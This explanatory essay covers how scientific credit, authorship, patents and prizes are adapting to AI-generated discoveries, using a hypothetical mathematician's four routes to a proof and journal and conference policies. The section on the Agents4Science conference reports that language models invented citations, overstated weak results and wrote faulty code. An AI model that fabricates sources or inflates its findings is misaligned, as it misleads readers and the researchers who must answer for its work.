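# How scientific credit and reward systems are adapting to AI-generated discoveries

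## What does scientific credit do, and how is it normally given?

Scientific credit is the recognition researchers give one another for contributing a result. Its rules assume a human discoverer, and they are a pressing issue in late 2026 because AI systems are producing major results, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which work on computer-checked mathematics, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

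Credit is the part of a scientist's reward that depends on results. In *The Economic Logic of "Open Science"*, the economist Paul David (2003) described academic rewards as having two parts. The first is a salary, usually tied to teaching, which scientists receive whether or not their research succeeds. The second varies with how other experts judge the work. It starts as reputation, which later leads to promotion, access to research funding, influence in professional bodies and sometimes a prize.

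Discoveries are hard to sell. As David explained, buyers want to know what an idea is before paying for it, but once they know it, they already have it. Ideas also spread at almost no cost, so the price any one buyer would pay is far below what the idea is worth to everyone. Science avoids these problems by making findings freely available and rewarding discoverers with reputation.

### Priority

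The classic account of that exchange is the sociologist Robert Merton's *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942). Merton listed four norms that scientists hold one another to, including "communism", by which he meant only the common ownership of findings. Discoverers have no special say over who uses their findings, but they receive recognition and esteem roughly in proportion to the importance of the finding. Boyle's law, for example, has Robert Boyle's name but does not belong to his heirs. Merton's example of a scientist who broke the norm was Henry Cavendish. People admired his talent but thought he was selfish to leave important discoveries unpublished.

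Another of the four norms, universalism, is that scientists should test a claim by the same impersonal standards whoever makes it. Taken at face value, this means they should check a theorem or a molecule that an AI system found as they would any other, but it doesn't determine who should get the esteem for it.

If esteem is the only property a scientist has in a discovery, fights over priority (the standing of having been first to a result) are to be expected, and Merton called the concern with priority a normal response. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz fought over the calculus, and their countries joined the dispute. Merton returned to priority disputes in 1957. According to *The reward system of science* (2017), the idea that science has an organised way of rewarding people who live up to its norms dates from that period. Merton conceded that crediting the right person makes knowledge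 itself neither richer nor poorer, but he thought repeated mistakes would harm individual scientists and science as an institution. As Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996) pointed out in *On Institutions That Produce and Disseminate Knowledge*, he left unclear exactly how the institution would suffer.

In *Toward a new economics of science* (1994), the economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David argued that science rewards results because funders cannot see how hard a researcher is working. Dasgupta restated the argument in a 1996 paper. Someone with nothing to show after three years may have been lazy, or may have worked hard and been unlucky. If funders paid for effort, anyone could claim to have tried. Other scientists can inspect a published result, so it makes sense to reward that instead.

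One reason to give the first finder nearly all the reward is that losers can copy. Once the winner announces a discovery, they can read it and say that they had it too. Outsiders usually can't tell how far behind they were, although the biologist Peter Medawar was confident that Linus Pauling would very soon have found the structure of DNA if James Watson and Francis Crick had not. So science, unlike a tennis tournament, mostly does not reward runners-up. David gave a second reason. A second ton of coal is worth about as much as the first, but a second paper with the same finding adds much less. A repeat helps to show whether the finding is reliable, but the reward for it is small.

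A scientist can claim priority only by making the finding public, and so gains the standing of discoverer by giving up exclusive possession of the knowledge. Waiting is dangerous because a rival may publish first and take all the credit. Scientists therefore hurry to publish, which is what everyone else wants from them, because others with different skills or equipment can use the finding and peers can look for mistakes in it. Tying priority to publication also fills the gap that Barba Navaretti and colleagues saw in Merton. Scientists will compete this way only if they can count on the credit going to whoever was first, so a community that keeps getting priority wrong weakens the incentive for everybody.

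Giving all the credit to whoever finishes first puts the whole risk on the researcher, which is why scientists also receive a fixed salary. Scientists hurry to publish finished work, but they often withhold partial results for fear that a rival will complete them. Strevens (2017), in *Scientific Sharing, Communism, and the Social Contract*, and Heesen, in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, have studied this problem with mathematical models.

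Researchers in a field settle priority among themselves rather than through an official body. They mostly compare publication dates, and they argue when the dates are close. The economic case for the priority rule also assumes that discoverers want credit. It matters little to society who makes a discovery, but scientists care a great deal about being first, and the rule uses that ambition to encourage research. An AI system has no career to advance, so if one makes the discovery, the promise of credit can only motivate the people who build or use it.

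### Authorship

Authorship means being named on a paper. It is the most common form of credit and the only one that comes with duties attached. The most explicit rules are probably those of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), a group whose recommendations many medical journals follow. Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must meet all four of these conditions:

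- a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to getting, analysing or interpreting the data;
- drafting the paper, or reviewing it critically for its intellectual content;
- final approval of the version that the journal will publish;
- agreement to be accountable for the whole work, so that someone properly investigates any question about its accuracy or integrity.

People who only raised money, ran the laboratory or edited the text do not qualify as authors and should be named in the acknowledgements.

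Researchers, rather than journals, decide who counts as an author, ideally when they plan the study, and they also choose the order of the names. If they cannot agree, ICMJE says their institution, not the journal editor, should investigate. The system therefore relies largely on trust. A byline also does not show who did what, so some journals now publish a list of each person's contributions.

A machine could conceivably do much of the work that the first two conditions require. The other two, approving the text and agreeing to answer for it, require somebody whom others can later question and blame. ICMJE does not allow chatbots to be listed as authors for this reason.

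### Inventorship

A patent is a right to exclude others from using an invention. According to the World Intellectual Property Organization's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the applicant makes the technical details public and in return gets exclusive control until the patent expires, after which anyone may use the invention. Unlike a scientific reputation, a patent is property that its owner can license or sell. The owner and the inventor can be different people, since inventorship concerns only who devised what the patent claims.

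In US law, who counts as an inventor depends on conception, which means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention in one's mind. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) restated this test in November 2025 in its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*. The inventor must have a particular solution in mind, not just a general goal or research plan, and it must be clear enough that someone of ordinary skill in the field could build it without long experiments. The USPTO normally presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors. Courts have developed the test by ruling on disputed cases.

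This test requires a human discoverer in two ways. Conception happens in a mind, and the statute, which USPTO quoted when it announced the guidance, defines an inventor as an "individual". The courts read that as a natural person, meaning a human being rather than a company or a machine.

Patents, like scientific priority, reward people for being early and for making their findings public. But the size of the reward depends on the market rather than the judgement of peers. Someone who finds a profitable use for an old principle can get rich while the person who discovered the principle gets nothing.

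The two systems can also conflict within one laboratory. Barba Navaretti and colleagues describe how this happened with the transistor, which a group at Bell Laboratories discovered in late December 1947. By one estimate, some twenty-five organisations could have made one if they had known only that it was possible. Bell wanted time to understand the device well enough to file patents. The inventors, John Bardeen and Walter Brattain, wanted to publish in the *Physical Review* and secure priority. Bell filed the first application in February 1948 and kept the discovery secret for about seven months, almost until the paper came out.

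### Prizes

A prize gives the winner credit and any money that comes with it, but hardly anything else. The winner gets no control over the discovery and takes on no new duty to answer for it. If a prizewinning result turns out to be wrong, its discoverers have to explain themselves because they are its authors.

Whoever endows a prize can write its rules, and a committee then chooses the winner. Donors can therefore reward things that the race to be first rewards poorly, such as a lifetime of useful work or a problem so hard that few people would risk a career on it. The Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize for the Riemann hypothesis is an example of the second. Usually, though, a prize comes after researchers in the field have already judged the work, and it adds to a reputation the winner already had. Prizes also tacitly assume that the discoverer is someone who can be honoured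 and can accept the money, and whose later work might benefit from it.

### What else credit is for

Credit rewards people for doing research and publishing it, but employers and funders also use it as a signal of skill. A university hiring a chemist cannot easily judge the candidate's chemistry, and a funding agency has the same difficulty when deciding between proposals. According to AcaWiki's summary of Dasgupta and David's *Toward a new economics of science*, scientific work is very costly for outsiders to monitor. Past credit is easier to use because people who understand the work have already assessed it.

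Credit is evidence of skill only if results are hard to get without that skill. A difficult proof under one person's name has been good evidence that the person can do difficult mathematics. If a machine supplied the proof, the theorem is just as valuable, but a hiring committee learns less from it about the candidate.

Credit also makes somebody answerable for errors. ICMJE asks the corresponding author to remain available after publication to respond to criticism and requests for data, so a reader who finds a mistake has someone to write to. It also expects authors to be able to say which co-authors are responsible for which parts. Being named gives authors a reason to be careful before they publish, since the reputation they hope to build will suffer if the result is bad.

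Answerability matters most when others cannot retrace the work. David observed that scientists trust results less when nobody can or will reveal the methods, and regard them as more like magic than additions to reliable knowledge. An author who can explain how a result came about removes some of that suspicion, but it is less clear what happens when the author doesn't fully know.

### Discoveries made with AI

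How far this applies to a result depends on what the AI system did. An AI-assisted discovery is a result to which both people and an AI system made substantial contributions. An AI-generated discovery is a result whose main ideas came from an AI system, while people set the goal or chose among its outputs. A mathematician who has a proof strategy and uses a model to fill in several difficult steps has made an AI-assisted discovery. If the same mathematician enters a conjecture and gets back a proof built on an idea that was new to everyone, the discovery is AI-generated. Many real cases will fall in between, and two honest people could read the same record and classify the case differently.

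Agents make the classification harder. An agent is an AI model that works through many steps on its own, using tools such as code and search. Someone who starts an agent in the evening and reads its report the next morning may not have seen the step where the main idea first appeared.

Mathematics has an advantage here because a computer can do much of the checking. In formal verification, a computer checks that every step of a proof follows from stated rules. Most recent AI proofs are checked this way in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. When a proof passes, readers no longer need to rely on the author's care for the individual steps. A person still has to confirm that the statement written in Lean is the one mathematicians intended, because a correct proof of a slightly different theorem would also pass.

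## Does a person who used AI deserve credit for the result?

Formal verification can show that a proof is correct, but it doesn't settle whether the person who obtained the proof deserves recognition for it. Philosophers disagree about this, and psychologists have measured what ordinary people think. An invented example makes the answers easier to compare. Ines, a mathematician, publishes a correct proof of a well-known conjecture about graphs. She could have got it in four ways:

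- The repaired lemma: Ines has worked out the whole proof, but one small supporting result (a lemma) fails in a special case, and an AI system fixes it.
- The borrowed idea: Ines has a strategy but has been stuck at the central step for a year. The AI system suggests a construction nobody had thought of, and she builds the rest of the proof around it.
- The steered search: Ines asks an agent for approaches. Over two weeks she rejects most of its output, recognises one promising line and keeps sending the agent back to it until there is a proof.
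- The overnight proof: Ines types in the conjecture and goes to bed. In the morning there is a finished proof in Lean. She confirms that the statement is the right one, but she cannot explain the argument.

### The achievement gap

In 2021 the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm made an argument about work in general that gives a reason to think Ines deserves much less credit for the overnight proof than for the repaired lemma. They argued that whether a result is somebody's achievement depends on four things: how valuable it is, whether the person brought it about by more than luck, how much effort, time or training they put in, and whether they acted voluntarily. When a machine takes over the demanding part, the result may be just as valuable, but the person puts in less and their actions are less closely connected to the result. Danaher and Nyholm called this an "achievement gap",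 meaning that something good has happened that no human can claim as an achievement.

Lottery winners cause their own wealth by buying a ticket, but we don't usually say they achieved it. Similarly, there would have been no proof that morning without Ines's overnight prompt, but anyone who typed in the same conjecture would probably have got one too.

Low effort alone does not show that there is a gap. A professional may find a marathon easier than a beginner does, but we admire the professional's run at least as much, because of the years of training behind it. Ines may have recognised the promising line in the steered search only because she had spent twenty years on graph theory. Danaher and Nyholm accept this kind of point and also allow that finding an easier way to do something can itself be an achievement.

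Critics have mostly questioned how much the argument proves. In *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, Scripter distinguishes a weak claim, that automation may open some achievement gaps, from a strong one, that people may lose more chances for achievement than they gain. *Workplace automation without achievement gaps* accepts the general worry about automation but finds the idea of an achievement gap ambiguous and less troubling. In science, the weak claim is hard to deny, since the overnight proof is an example. The strong claim depends on what mathematicians do with the time they save, which the philosophical argument can't settle.

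### Credit and blame

Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues, including Danaher and Nyholm, extended the argument to blame in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (2023). They argued that a person must put in some effort, show some talent or make some sacrifice to deserve credit for a good outcome, whereas carelessness is enough to deserve blame for a bad one. So AI makes credit harder to earn but doesn't make blame easier to avoid. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) describes users in this position as "losing on both sides". If Ines had misread the Lean statement and announced a theorem she didn't have, her colleagues could fairly have blamed her for not checking, even though she would have earned little credit if she had been right.

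*Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 1,802 people in four countries. Each participant read one story about Robin, who wrote a blog post without AI, with a standard language model, or with a personalised model given extra training on Robin's earlier writing. Robin only skimmed the post before publishing it, and it turned out to be either very useful or full of harmful disinformation. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100. The table gives the differences in points, with Cohen's d in brackets. Cohen's d divides a difference by the spread of people's answers; researchers conventionally call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

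| Country (participants) | Credit: standard model compared with no AI | Credit: personalised compared with standard model | Blame: standard model compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom (448) | −18.5 (0.74) | +14.3 (0.58) | +11.4 (0.67) |
| United States (463) | −24.7 (0.96) | +17.6 (0.68) | +5.5, not significant |
| China (603) | −11.8 (0.59) | +5.1, not significant | −3.1, not significant |
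| Singapore (288) | no usable data | +17.6 (0.68) | no usable data |

Credit fell wherever the researchers could compare using a standard model with using no AI. They could not make this comparison in Singapore, because a programming error spoiled the no-AI stories there. Blame did not fall significantly anywhere, and it rose in Britain, which the theory had not predicted. Blame ratings were higher than credit ratings throughout, but this is weak evidence for the theory, because the same was true without AI and the two scales may not be comparable.

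Personalising the model restored most of the credit. In the three countries with usable data, Robin got about as much credit for a good post written with the personalised model as for one written by hand. Blame was mostly the same for both kinds of model. Chinese participants blamed Robin about five points more for using the personalised one, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for factors such as experience with AI. Some participants said the personalised output was Robin's own earlier work. That probably overstates Robin's contribution, because the model had already learned from other people's writing before it was trained on Robin's. Earp and colleagues could not tell whether participants were rewarding effort or creativity.

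Losing credit can cost people money. In the first of eleven studies in *The AI Penalization Effect* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2025), 303 people imagined hiring a graphic designer for about an hour's work. They offered $47 on average when nobody mentioned AI and $33 when the designer had asked to use it (d = 1.23). The penalty persisted when the researchers held the quality of the work constant, and when they used real gig workers and real payments. Two of the studies traced the penalty to a belief that AI users deserve less credit. Office workers may lose credit too. The Next Web's *Bosses want you to use AI. Then they credit the AI* describes a worker who spent more than a year speeding up a manufacturing process. Her manager then asked her to present the project as if Claude had done it.

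The evidence on blame is less clear. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), fifty people read about a bad outcome involving an AI system and its user, and gave the system an average blame rating of 78 and the user 45. So people don't always put most of the blame on the user. But the study does not refute the asymmetry, because it had no version in which the person acted without AI. None of these experiments asked scientists to judge scientific work. Robin also never checked anything carefully, so a researcher who spent a month verifying an AI's output might get more credit than Robin did.

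### Is an AI system an instrument or a colleague?

One argument for crediting the user is that AI is just another instrument. *More-than-human science* points out that scientists have long depended on microscopes, telescopes and Geiger counters. Galileo's telescope, for example, gets no credit for the discovery of Jupiter's moons. According to *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026), leading journals took a similar position in 2023, treating machines as important tools for people who pose hypotheses, design experiments and interpret the results.

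Comparing AI to an instrument works when the person decides what the instrument should do and then interprets the result. A mathematician who uses computer algebra to expand a long expression has chosen the operation and knows what kind of answer to expect. The repaired lemma is a similar case. It doesn't matter that Ines might have failed without help, because an astronomer can't detect radio waves without instruments either.

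The journals' description of a person using a tool does not apply when the system supplies the idea. Ines designed nothing for the overnight proof and could not interpret the result, so she does not fit that description.

A large collaboration is a better comparison for the steered search. Papers from the particle physics laboratory CERN can list thousands of people, none of whom did everything, and group leaders earn credit for choosing problems and judging their students' attempts. Ines did much the same with her agent. But students get a share of the credit, and colleagues can question them about their part. A student also has a reason to object when a leader claims too much. An AI system has no such reason, so nothing stops Ines from taking its share as well as her own. The comparison also gives little support for claiming credit for the overnight proof, since ICMJE does not accept running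 the laboratory as grounds for authorship even among human colleagues.

### The candidates for credit

The best argument for crediting the user is that guiding AI takes skill. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) expects scientists to spend more of their time overseeing models, designing prompts and setting constraints, and warns that credit and money may become unfairly concentrated if nobody records those contributions. *What Makes Creation Human?* adds that an author must be able to defend the work, respond to challenges and retract it if necessary. This supports naming Ines on the paper more than it supports admiring her for the result. A head of department can promise to deal with any errors in a colleague's paper without having proved its theorem. Users may also misjudge how much they contributed. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) cites findings that AI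 may have little influence on a project's overall direction while shaping many small decisions that users don't always notice.

Developers may have spent years of difficult work building the system that produced the idea, but they did not aim that work at Ines's conjecture. Danaher and Nyholm thought that even the designers of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, could not claim its winning moves, because the program had learned them by itself. Similarly, an engineer who keeps a particle accelerator cold is highly skilled and hard to replace, but is not the discoverer of each new particle. Developers have a stronger claim if they chose the problem and built the system to solve it, though in that case they are also users.

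Everything a model produces also depends on the people whose work it was trained on. Creative Commons' *Attribution & AI Outputs* (2026) argues that naming sources credits those who made a work possible and helps readers decide whether to trust it. But these sources are hard to identify. Researchers at MIT's computer science laboratory described "attribution decay" in image generators, in which each training example matters less to a given output as the number of examples grows. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) reports their conclusion that, for large models, it may often be impossible to say whose work went into a picture. Crediting sources may be easier for proofs, since a proof that relies on a known theorem can cite it even if no one can trace the theorem through the training data.

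Duede and Friedman (2025), in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, make the most developed case for crediting the AI itself. They argue that discovering something means revealing or bridging a gap in what a field knows, and that this requires no particular mental abilities. Their main example is a problem in which items of different sizes arrive one at a time and have to go into as few bins as possible. Researchers had a language model write rules for choosing a bin, tested each rule automatically, and fed the better ones back to the model, for about a million rounds. This produced a new rule that packs bins tightly but avoids leaving small, useless spaces.

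A common objection is that a finding is a discovery only if it expresses the finder's competence in the field. Otherwise, the farmers who dug up pieces of China's Terracotta Army in 1974 would have made an archaeological discovery. Duede and Friedman reply with the example of Jocelyn Bell Burnell, who discovered pulsars as a second-year doctoral student after noticing marks in a radio telescope's recordings that she could not explain. But she knew what normal recordings looked like, saw that these were different and kept investigating. That seems like a fairly important kind of competence, so the example is less decisive than they suggest.

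They also have to explain why calculators are not discoverers. They answer that calculators only speed up work people could do in principle, whereas the bin-packing researchers could not have found their rule alone. But Bell Burnell could not have discovered pulsars without the telescope. A better distinction may be that the telescope recorded a signal which a person had to notice, while the language model proposed the rule. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot scientist for yeast genetics that did even more. Adam formed hypotheses, chose experiments to decide between them, carried them out and updated its probabilities.

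An AI system can be called a discoverer without being rewarded, and Duede and Friedman say they are not proposing AI systems for prizes. Their argument also relies on what sounds natural to say, which is easy to influence. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) told some people that an artist had used AI as a tool and others that the AI was an artist. The second group held the AI more responsible.

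Perhaps nobody deserves credit for the result. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) notes that some philosophers regard AI outputs as authorless works. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) argues that research is valuable to the extent that it helps people, and that few people outside research would care who typed the prompt. A patient who takes a new drug has no reason to care, but a university deciding whom to hire still needs to know what each candidate did.

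Khosrowi, Finn and Clark think it is a mistake to look for a single creator and would instead divide credit by degree among users, developers, AI systems and the people who produced the training data. For scientific discoveries, each share would depend on factors such as originality, effort, independence and how hard the contribution would be to replace. People seem to judge credit in a somewhat similar way. The knowledge workers surveyed by He, Houde and Weisz (2025), in *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, considered several criteria, including the quality of each contribution. However, shares are difficult to use in practice because a name is either on a paper or not, and an AI system can do nothing with its share.

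### The four proofs compared

Applied to Ines, the views give roughly these answers:

| View | Repaired lemma | Borrowed idea | Steered search | Overnight proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit follows personal achievement | Ines, almost entirely | Ines, except for the central idea | Ines, for judgement and direction | Almost none for Ines |
| AI is an instrument | Ines | Ines | Ines | Ines |
| Credit goes to whoever can defend the work | Ines | Ines | Ines, if she understands the proof | Doubtful, as she cannot explain it |
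| Developers deserve credit | Thanks for a tool | A small share | A small share | The largest human share |
| Earlier authors deserve credit | Ordinary citations | Also the idea's sources, if traceable | The same | The same, but hardest to trace |
| AI can discover | Ines discovered the proof | The system found the central idea | The system found the proof under Ines's direction | The system discovered it |
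| Credit comes in shares | Mostly Ines | Ines and the system | Ines, the system and its developers | Mostly the system and its developers |
| Some works have no author | Ines keeps her credit | Ines keeps her credit | Depends on how much she added | Nobody gets credit |

Almost everyone would credit Ines for the repaired lemma. The instrument view gives her the same credit in all four cases, which counts against it, because the four proofs differ greatly in what they show about her ability. It seems more reasonable to credit her for what she contributed and to treat responsibility for the paper as a separate duty, which she takes on in every case by publishing it. Much of the credit for the overnight proof then belongs to no person, which is strange only if every theorem must have a human discoverer.

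This is hard to apply because all four routes could end in the same published proof, so readers would have to rely on Ines's own account of how she found it. If mathematicians react as the participants in Kim and colleagues' studies did, she will lose some of the credit by giving an honest account.

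## Can an AI be an author, and who answers for a paper it helped to write?

Almost all journals that have rules on AI prohibit listing an AI system as an author. They hold the people who sign a paper responsible for all of it, including any parts a machine wrote. Most also require authors to disclose whether and how they used AI, so Ines would have to give the honest account that may reduce the credit she gets.

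The ban spread within a few months. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by January several papers had listed it as an author, including a preprint about how well it did on the US medical licensing exam and an editorial in a nursing education journal. *Nature* and *Science* ruled out AI authors that month. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers, did the same in February 2023, and ICMJE followed in May. *Science* at first banned AI-generated text too but now lets authors use AI for writing help if they declare it.

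### The rules in 2026

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, sorted 5,114 leading journals by their AI policies as of January 2025. Of these, 3,556 let authors use AI but required them to disclose it, 27 prohibited it, and two allowed it without disclosure. The other 1,529 had no policy that He and Bu could identify. By October, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure.

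ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations in January. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* says authors should check and edit whatever a tool produced, make sure it contains no plagiarism, and never cite AI-generated material as a primary source. Failing to disclose AI use may count as misconduct in some circumstances. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* asks reviewers and editors to be equally open about using AI.

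COPE has a similar rule, and the American Mathematical Society has adopted COPE's wording in *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, so the rule applies to mathematicians like Ines who publish in the society's journals. *Top 100 Publishers’ Author Guidelines on Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes Springer's version, that language models "do not currently satisfy our authorship criteria". The word "currently" leaves room for a change, but Springer's reason is that nobody can hold a model accountable, and a more capable model would not obviously be easier to hold accountable.

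arXiv, the website where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, has the most concrete penalty. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, reminded authors that everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for its contents, however they came about, as Research Information reported. Authors who post unchecked output from a language model now risk a one-year suspension. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that this requires "incontrovertible evidence". Examples are citations to papers that don't exist, or a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers. After the year is up, some authors must get their next papers through peer review before arXiv will take them, typically three times.

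For its 2026 meeting, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences, required authors to disclose any use of a language model. The organisers based this rule on their code of ethics, under which authors must acknowledge all contributions and contributors can expect credit. This basis is slightly odd, since a model has no use for credit. For 2027 the organisers replaced the blanket rule with the *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers*, which lists common research tasks and whether authors must disclose AI use for each. Authors report their AI use in the submission form and in a compulsory section of the paper that doesn't count towards the page limit.

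### Would the same reasons exclude a consortium or a company?

COPE's reasons for the ban are that an AI tool cannot take responsibility for the work, declare conflicts of interest, or manage copyright and licence agreements. ICMJE's condition that every author approve the final version suggests another reason, that an AI tool cannot give consent. But journals also publish papers under the names of research consortia and companies, which are not human either.

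All the bodies give accountability as their reason. A consortium can be held accountable because its name stands for particular people. ICMJE allows a group name in the byline, but the corresponding author must identify the members who take credit and responsibility, and those members should have full confidence in one another's work. The Council of Science Editors' earlier recommendations on group authors, CSE (2005), also distinguish members who take responsibility for an article from those who only contributed to the work.

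In practice, nobody on a physics paper with three thousand names can defend all of it. Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, discusses Levy's argument that if large human collaborations often have no one who can answer for a whole paper, the same lack can't be what disqualifies an AI system. arXiv's practice gives Levy some support. It normally holds all co-authors jointly responsible, but if an offending paper came from a team of thousands, it would rely on the collaboration to find and punish whoever had posted the paper without clearance, rather than suspend everyone.

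One solution, which Levy considers and Mirończuk develops, is to require each author to answer only for their own contribution. Mirończuk's standard is "authorial warrant", the ability to understand, justify and defend the claims one contributed. On this view, a member of a large collaboration can qualify as an author, but a language model can't because it doesn't understand its claims and can't bear responsibility.

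The part about understanding is more doubtful, because a system that found Ines's overnight proof could probably give a justification for any step on request, which Ines could not do. The part about responsibility is stronger. Researchers have a reason to check their work because arXiv can suspend them for a year and a university can dismiss them, but the threat of suspension gives a model no such reason. Journals do list researchers who died before publication and can't be punished either, but those researchers could have answered for the work while they were doing it.

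Consent also distinguishes language models from consortia and companies fairly well. Sigurðsson described adding an author without their knowledge as major misconduct, and arXiv has had cases in which outsiders added a whole collaboration to a paper without telling it. A consortium or company consents through authorized people. A language model can output an approval too, but its user can keep asking until it does, so the approval protects nobody.

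COPE argues that AI tools, as "non-legal entities", cannot say whether they have conflicts of interest. Many consortia are not legal entities either, and ICMJE handles this by having individual members fill in the forms. Readers might well want to know about an AI system's connections, for instance if the paper compares its maker's products with a rival's, but the human authors can declare those. Disclosure therefore doesn't require an AI author, and COPE's point is a weak argument against allowing one.

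Copyright is the weakest of the four. Work that US federal employees do as part of their jobs has no copyright in the United States, yet those employees are still considered authors. The ability to license a text determines who can sign the publisher's form, but it doesn't determine who did the research.

A company easily passes the two legal tests, since it can own copyright, declare its interests and be sued. OpenAI put the company's name on its September 2026 paper about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and credit for the result is in dispute. But readers can't learn from a company's name which person can explain a choice in the argument or say where an idea came from. ICMJE's rule for groups would require named people as well. This matters less for correctness when a computer has checked the proof, but in a dispute about credit, readers particularly want to know who did what.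 If a company's name alone were enough, the maker of an AI system could sign in its place, and the ban on AI authors would have little effect.

### A conference that required AI authors

In October 2025, researchers from Stanford University and the company Together AI held an online conference, Agents4Science, at which every paper had to have an AI system as first author, though people could be co-authors. The organisers argued in *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (Agents4Science, 2025) that existing norms push researchers to hide or play down AI's contribution, which makes that contribution hard to study. They wanted a low-risk place where researchers had no reason to hide it.

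*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the conference received 315 submissions and rejected 62 as incomplete. Three language models scored the remaining 253, human experts assessed the 79 with the best scores, and the committee accepted 48, or 19% of the complete papers. Most of the accepted papers named a single model as first author, and about a quarter named several. OpenAI's GPT models appeared on 62.5% of the accepted papers.

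Authors also had to estimate the AI's share of the work at four stages: forming the hypothesis, designing and running the experiments, analysing the results, and writing. They put it at 95% or more at every stage in 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of accepted papers. Bianchi and colleagues took this as a sign that better papers had more human involvement, but the evidence is weak. The 14.9% is only about seven papers, and papers in which AI did most of the work at every stage made up nearly the same share of submissions (56.7%) as of acceptances (55.3%). Authors at this conference, unlike most others, also had a reason to exaggerate what the AI had done.

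An automated check searched the web for every work that the papers cited. It found no problem in 111 papers, about 44%, and flagged at least one reference as possibly invented in each of the others. Some authors reported that the models had overstated weak results or written faulty code. Bianchi and colleagues concluded that human co-authors need to check references carefully. Although the conference listed AI as first author, the human co-authors still had to answer for the papers.

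Outside experts quoted by Science Media Centre Spain disagreed about whether the exercise was useful. The computer scientist David Powers thought it was an interesting experiment, while another commentator called it "a satire of the present" and argued that there is no science without human intellectual work.

### Machine-written papers at ordinary venues

The Tokyo company Sakana AI tested whether a machine-written paper could pass ordinary peer review. Its system, The AI Scientist, comes up with ideas, writes and runs the code, analyses the results and writes the paper. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team sent three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, with the organisers' permission. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers were AI-generated, but not which ones. One of the three received scores of 6,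 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold.

This was a fairly low bar, since the workshop accepted 70% of submissions. The other two papers did not meet it, and the team judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference. People had also picked the most promising outputs at each stage, although they did not edit the papers.

The team had decided in advance to withdraw any paper that was accepted. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* explains that researchers had not yet decided whether they wanted AI-generated manuscripts in the same venues as human ones. Because the accepted paper was withdrawn, nobody had to answer for it as its author. The people who built the system signed the account of it that *Nature* published in March 2026 (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

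Other teams have listed only themselves as authors. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a research system that automated part of a project on training neural networks. The researchers checked and edited the manuscript thoroughly and submitted it to the artificial life conference ALIFE 2026, which accepted it for a talk. They describe the system as a tool and keep responsibility for the methods and claims. This is the ordinary way to publish such work under the present rules. Because the byline doesn't show that a machine was involved, readers have to rely on disclosure.

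### What authors must disclose

ICMJE says journals should ask authors at submission whether they used AI in producing the work. Authors who did should describe the use in both the cover letter and the paper. AI help with writing goes in the acknowledgements, and the use of AI to collect data, analyse it or make figures goes in the methods section.

Some publishers exempt minor uses of AI from disclosure. Elsevier does not ask about spell-checkers or reference managers, and Springer Nature lets authors leave out AI-assisted copy editing. The usual argument for these exemptions is that readers learn little from a statement about help with grammar. *Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence* adds that such a statement may unfairly disadvantage people who rely on these tools for their English. It proposes that authors tell editors about all AI use, but tell readers only about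 uses that could affect the science.

Resnik and Hosseini propose a more detailed scheme, which Mirończuk summarises. Disclosure would be mandatory when the use of AI is intentional and substantial, for example when it produces evidence or analysis that affects the conclusions. It would be optional for editing, finding references, brainstorming and feedback on existing ideas, and unnecessary for incidental uses such as a suggested phrase. This sounds sensible except for its treatment of brainstorming. The construction that saved Ines's proof in the borrowed-idea case was the most important idea in her paper, yet it could easily have come from a brainstorming session with AI, which she would usually not have to disclose.

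Alex Glynn, who works on research literacy at the University of Louisville, told Bradford in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use* that publishers should stop exempting "light editing" from disclosure rules, because nobody can say where it ends. The journal editors interviewed for *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure* mostly wanted authors to state which tool they used, what they used it for, and that they take responsibility for the result. In the editors' experience, even these statements were often missing or in the wrong place.

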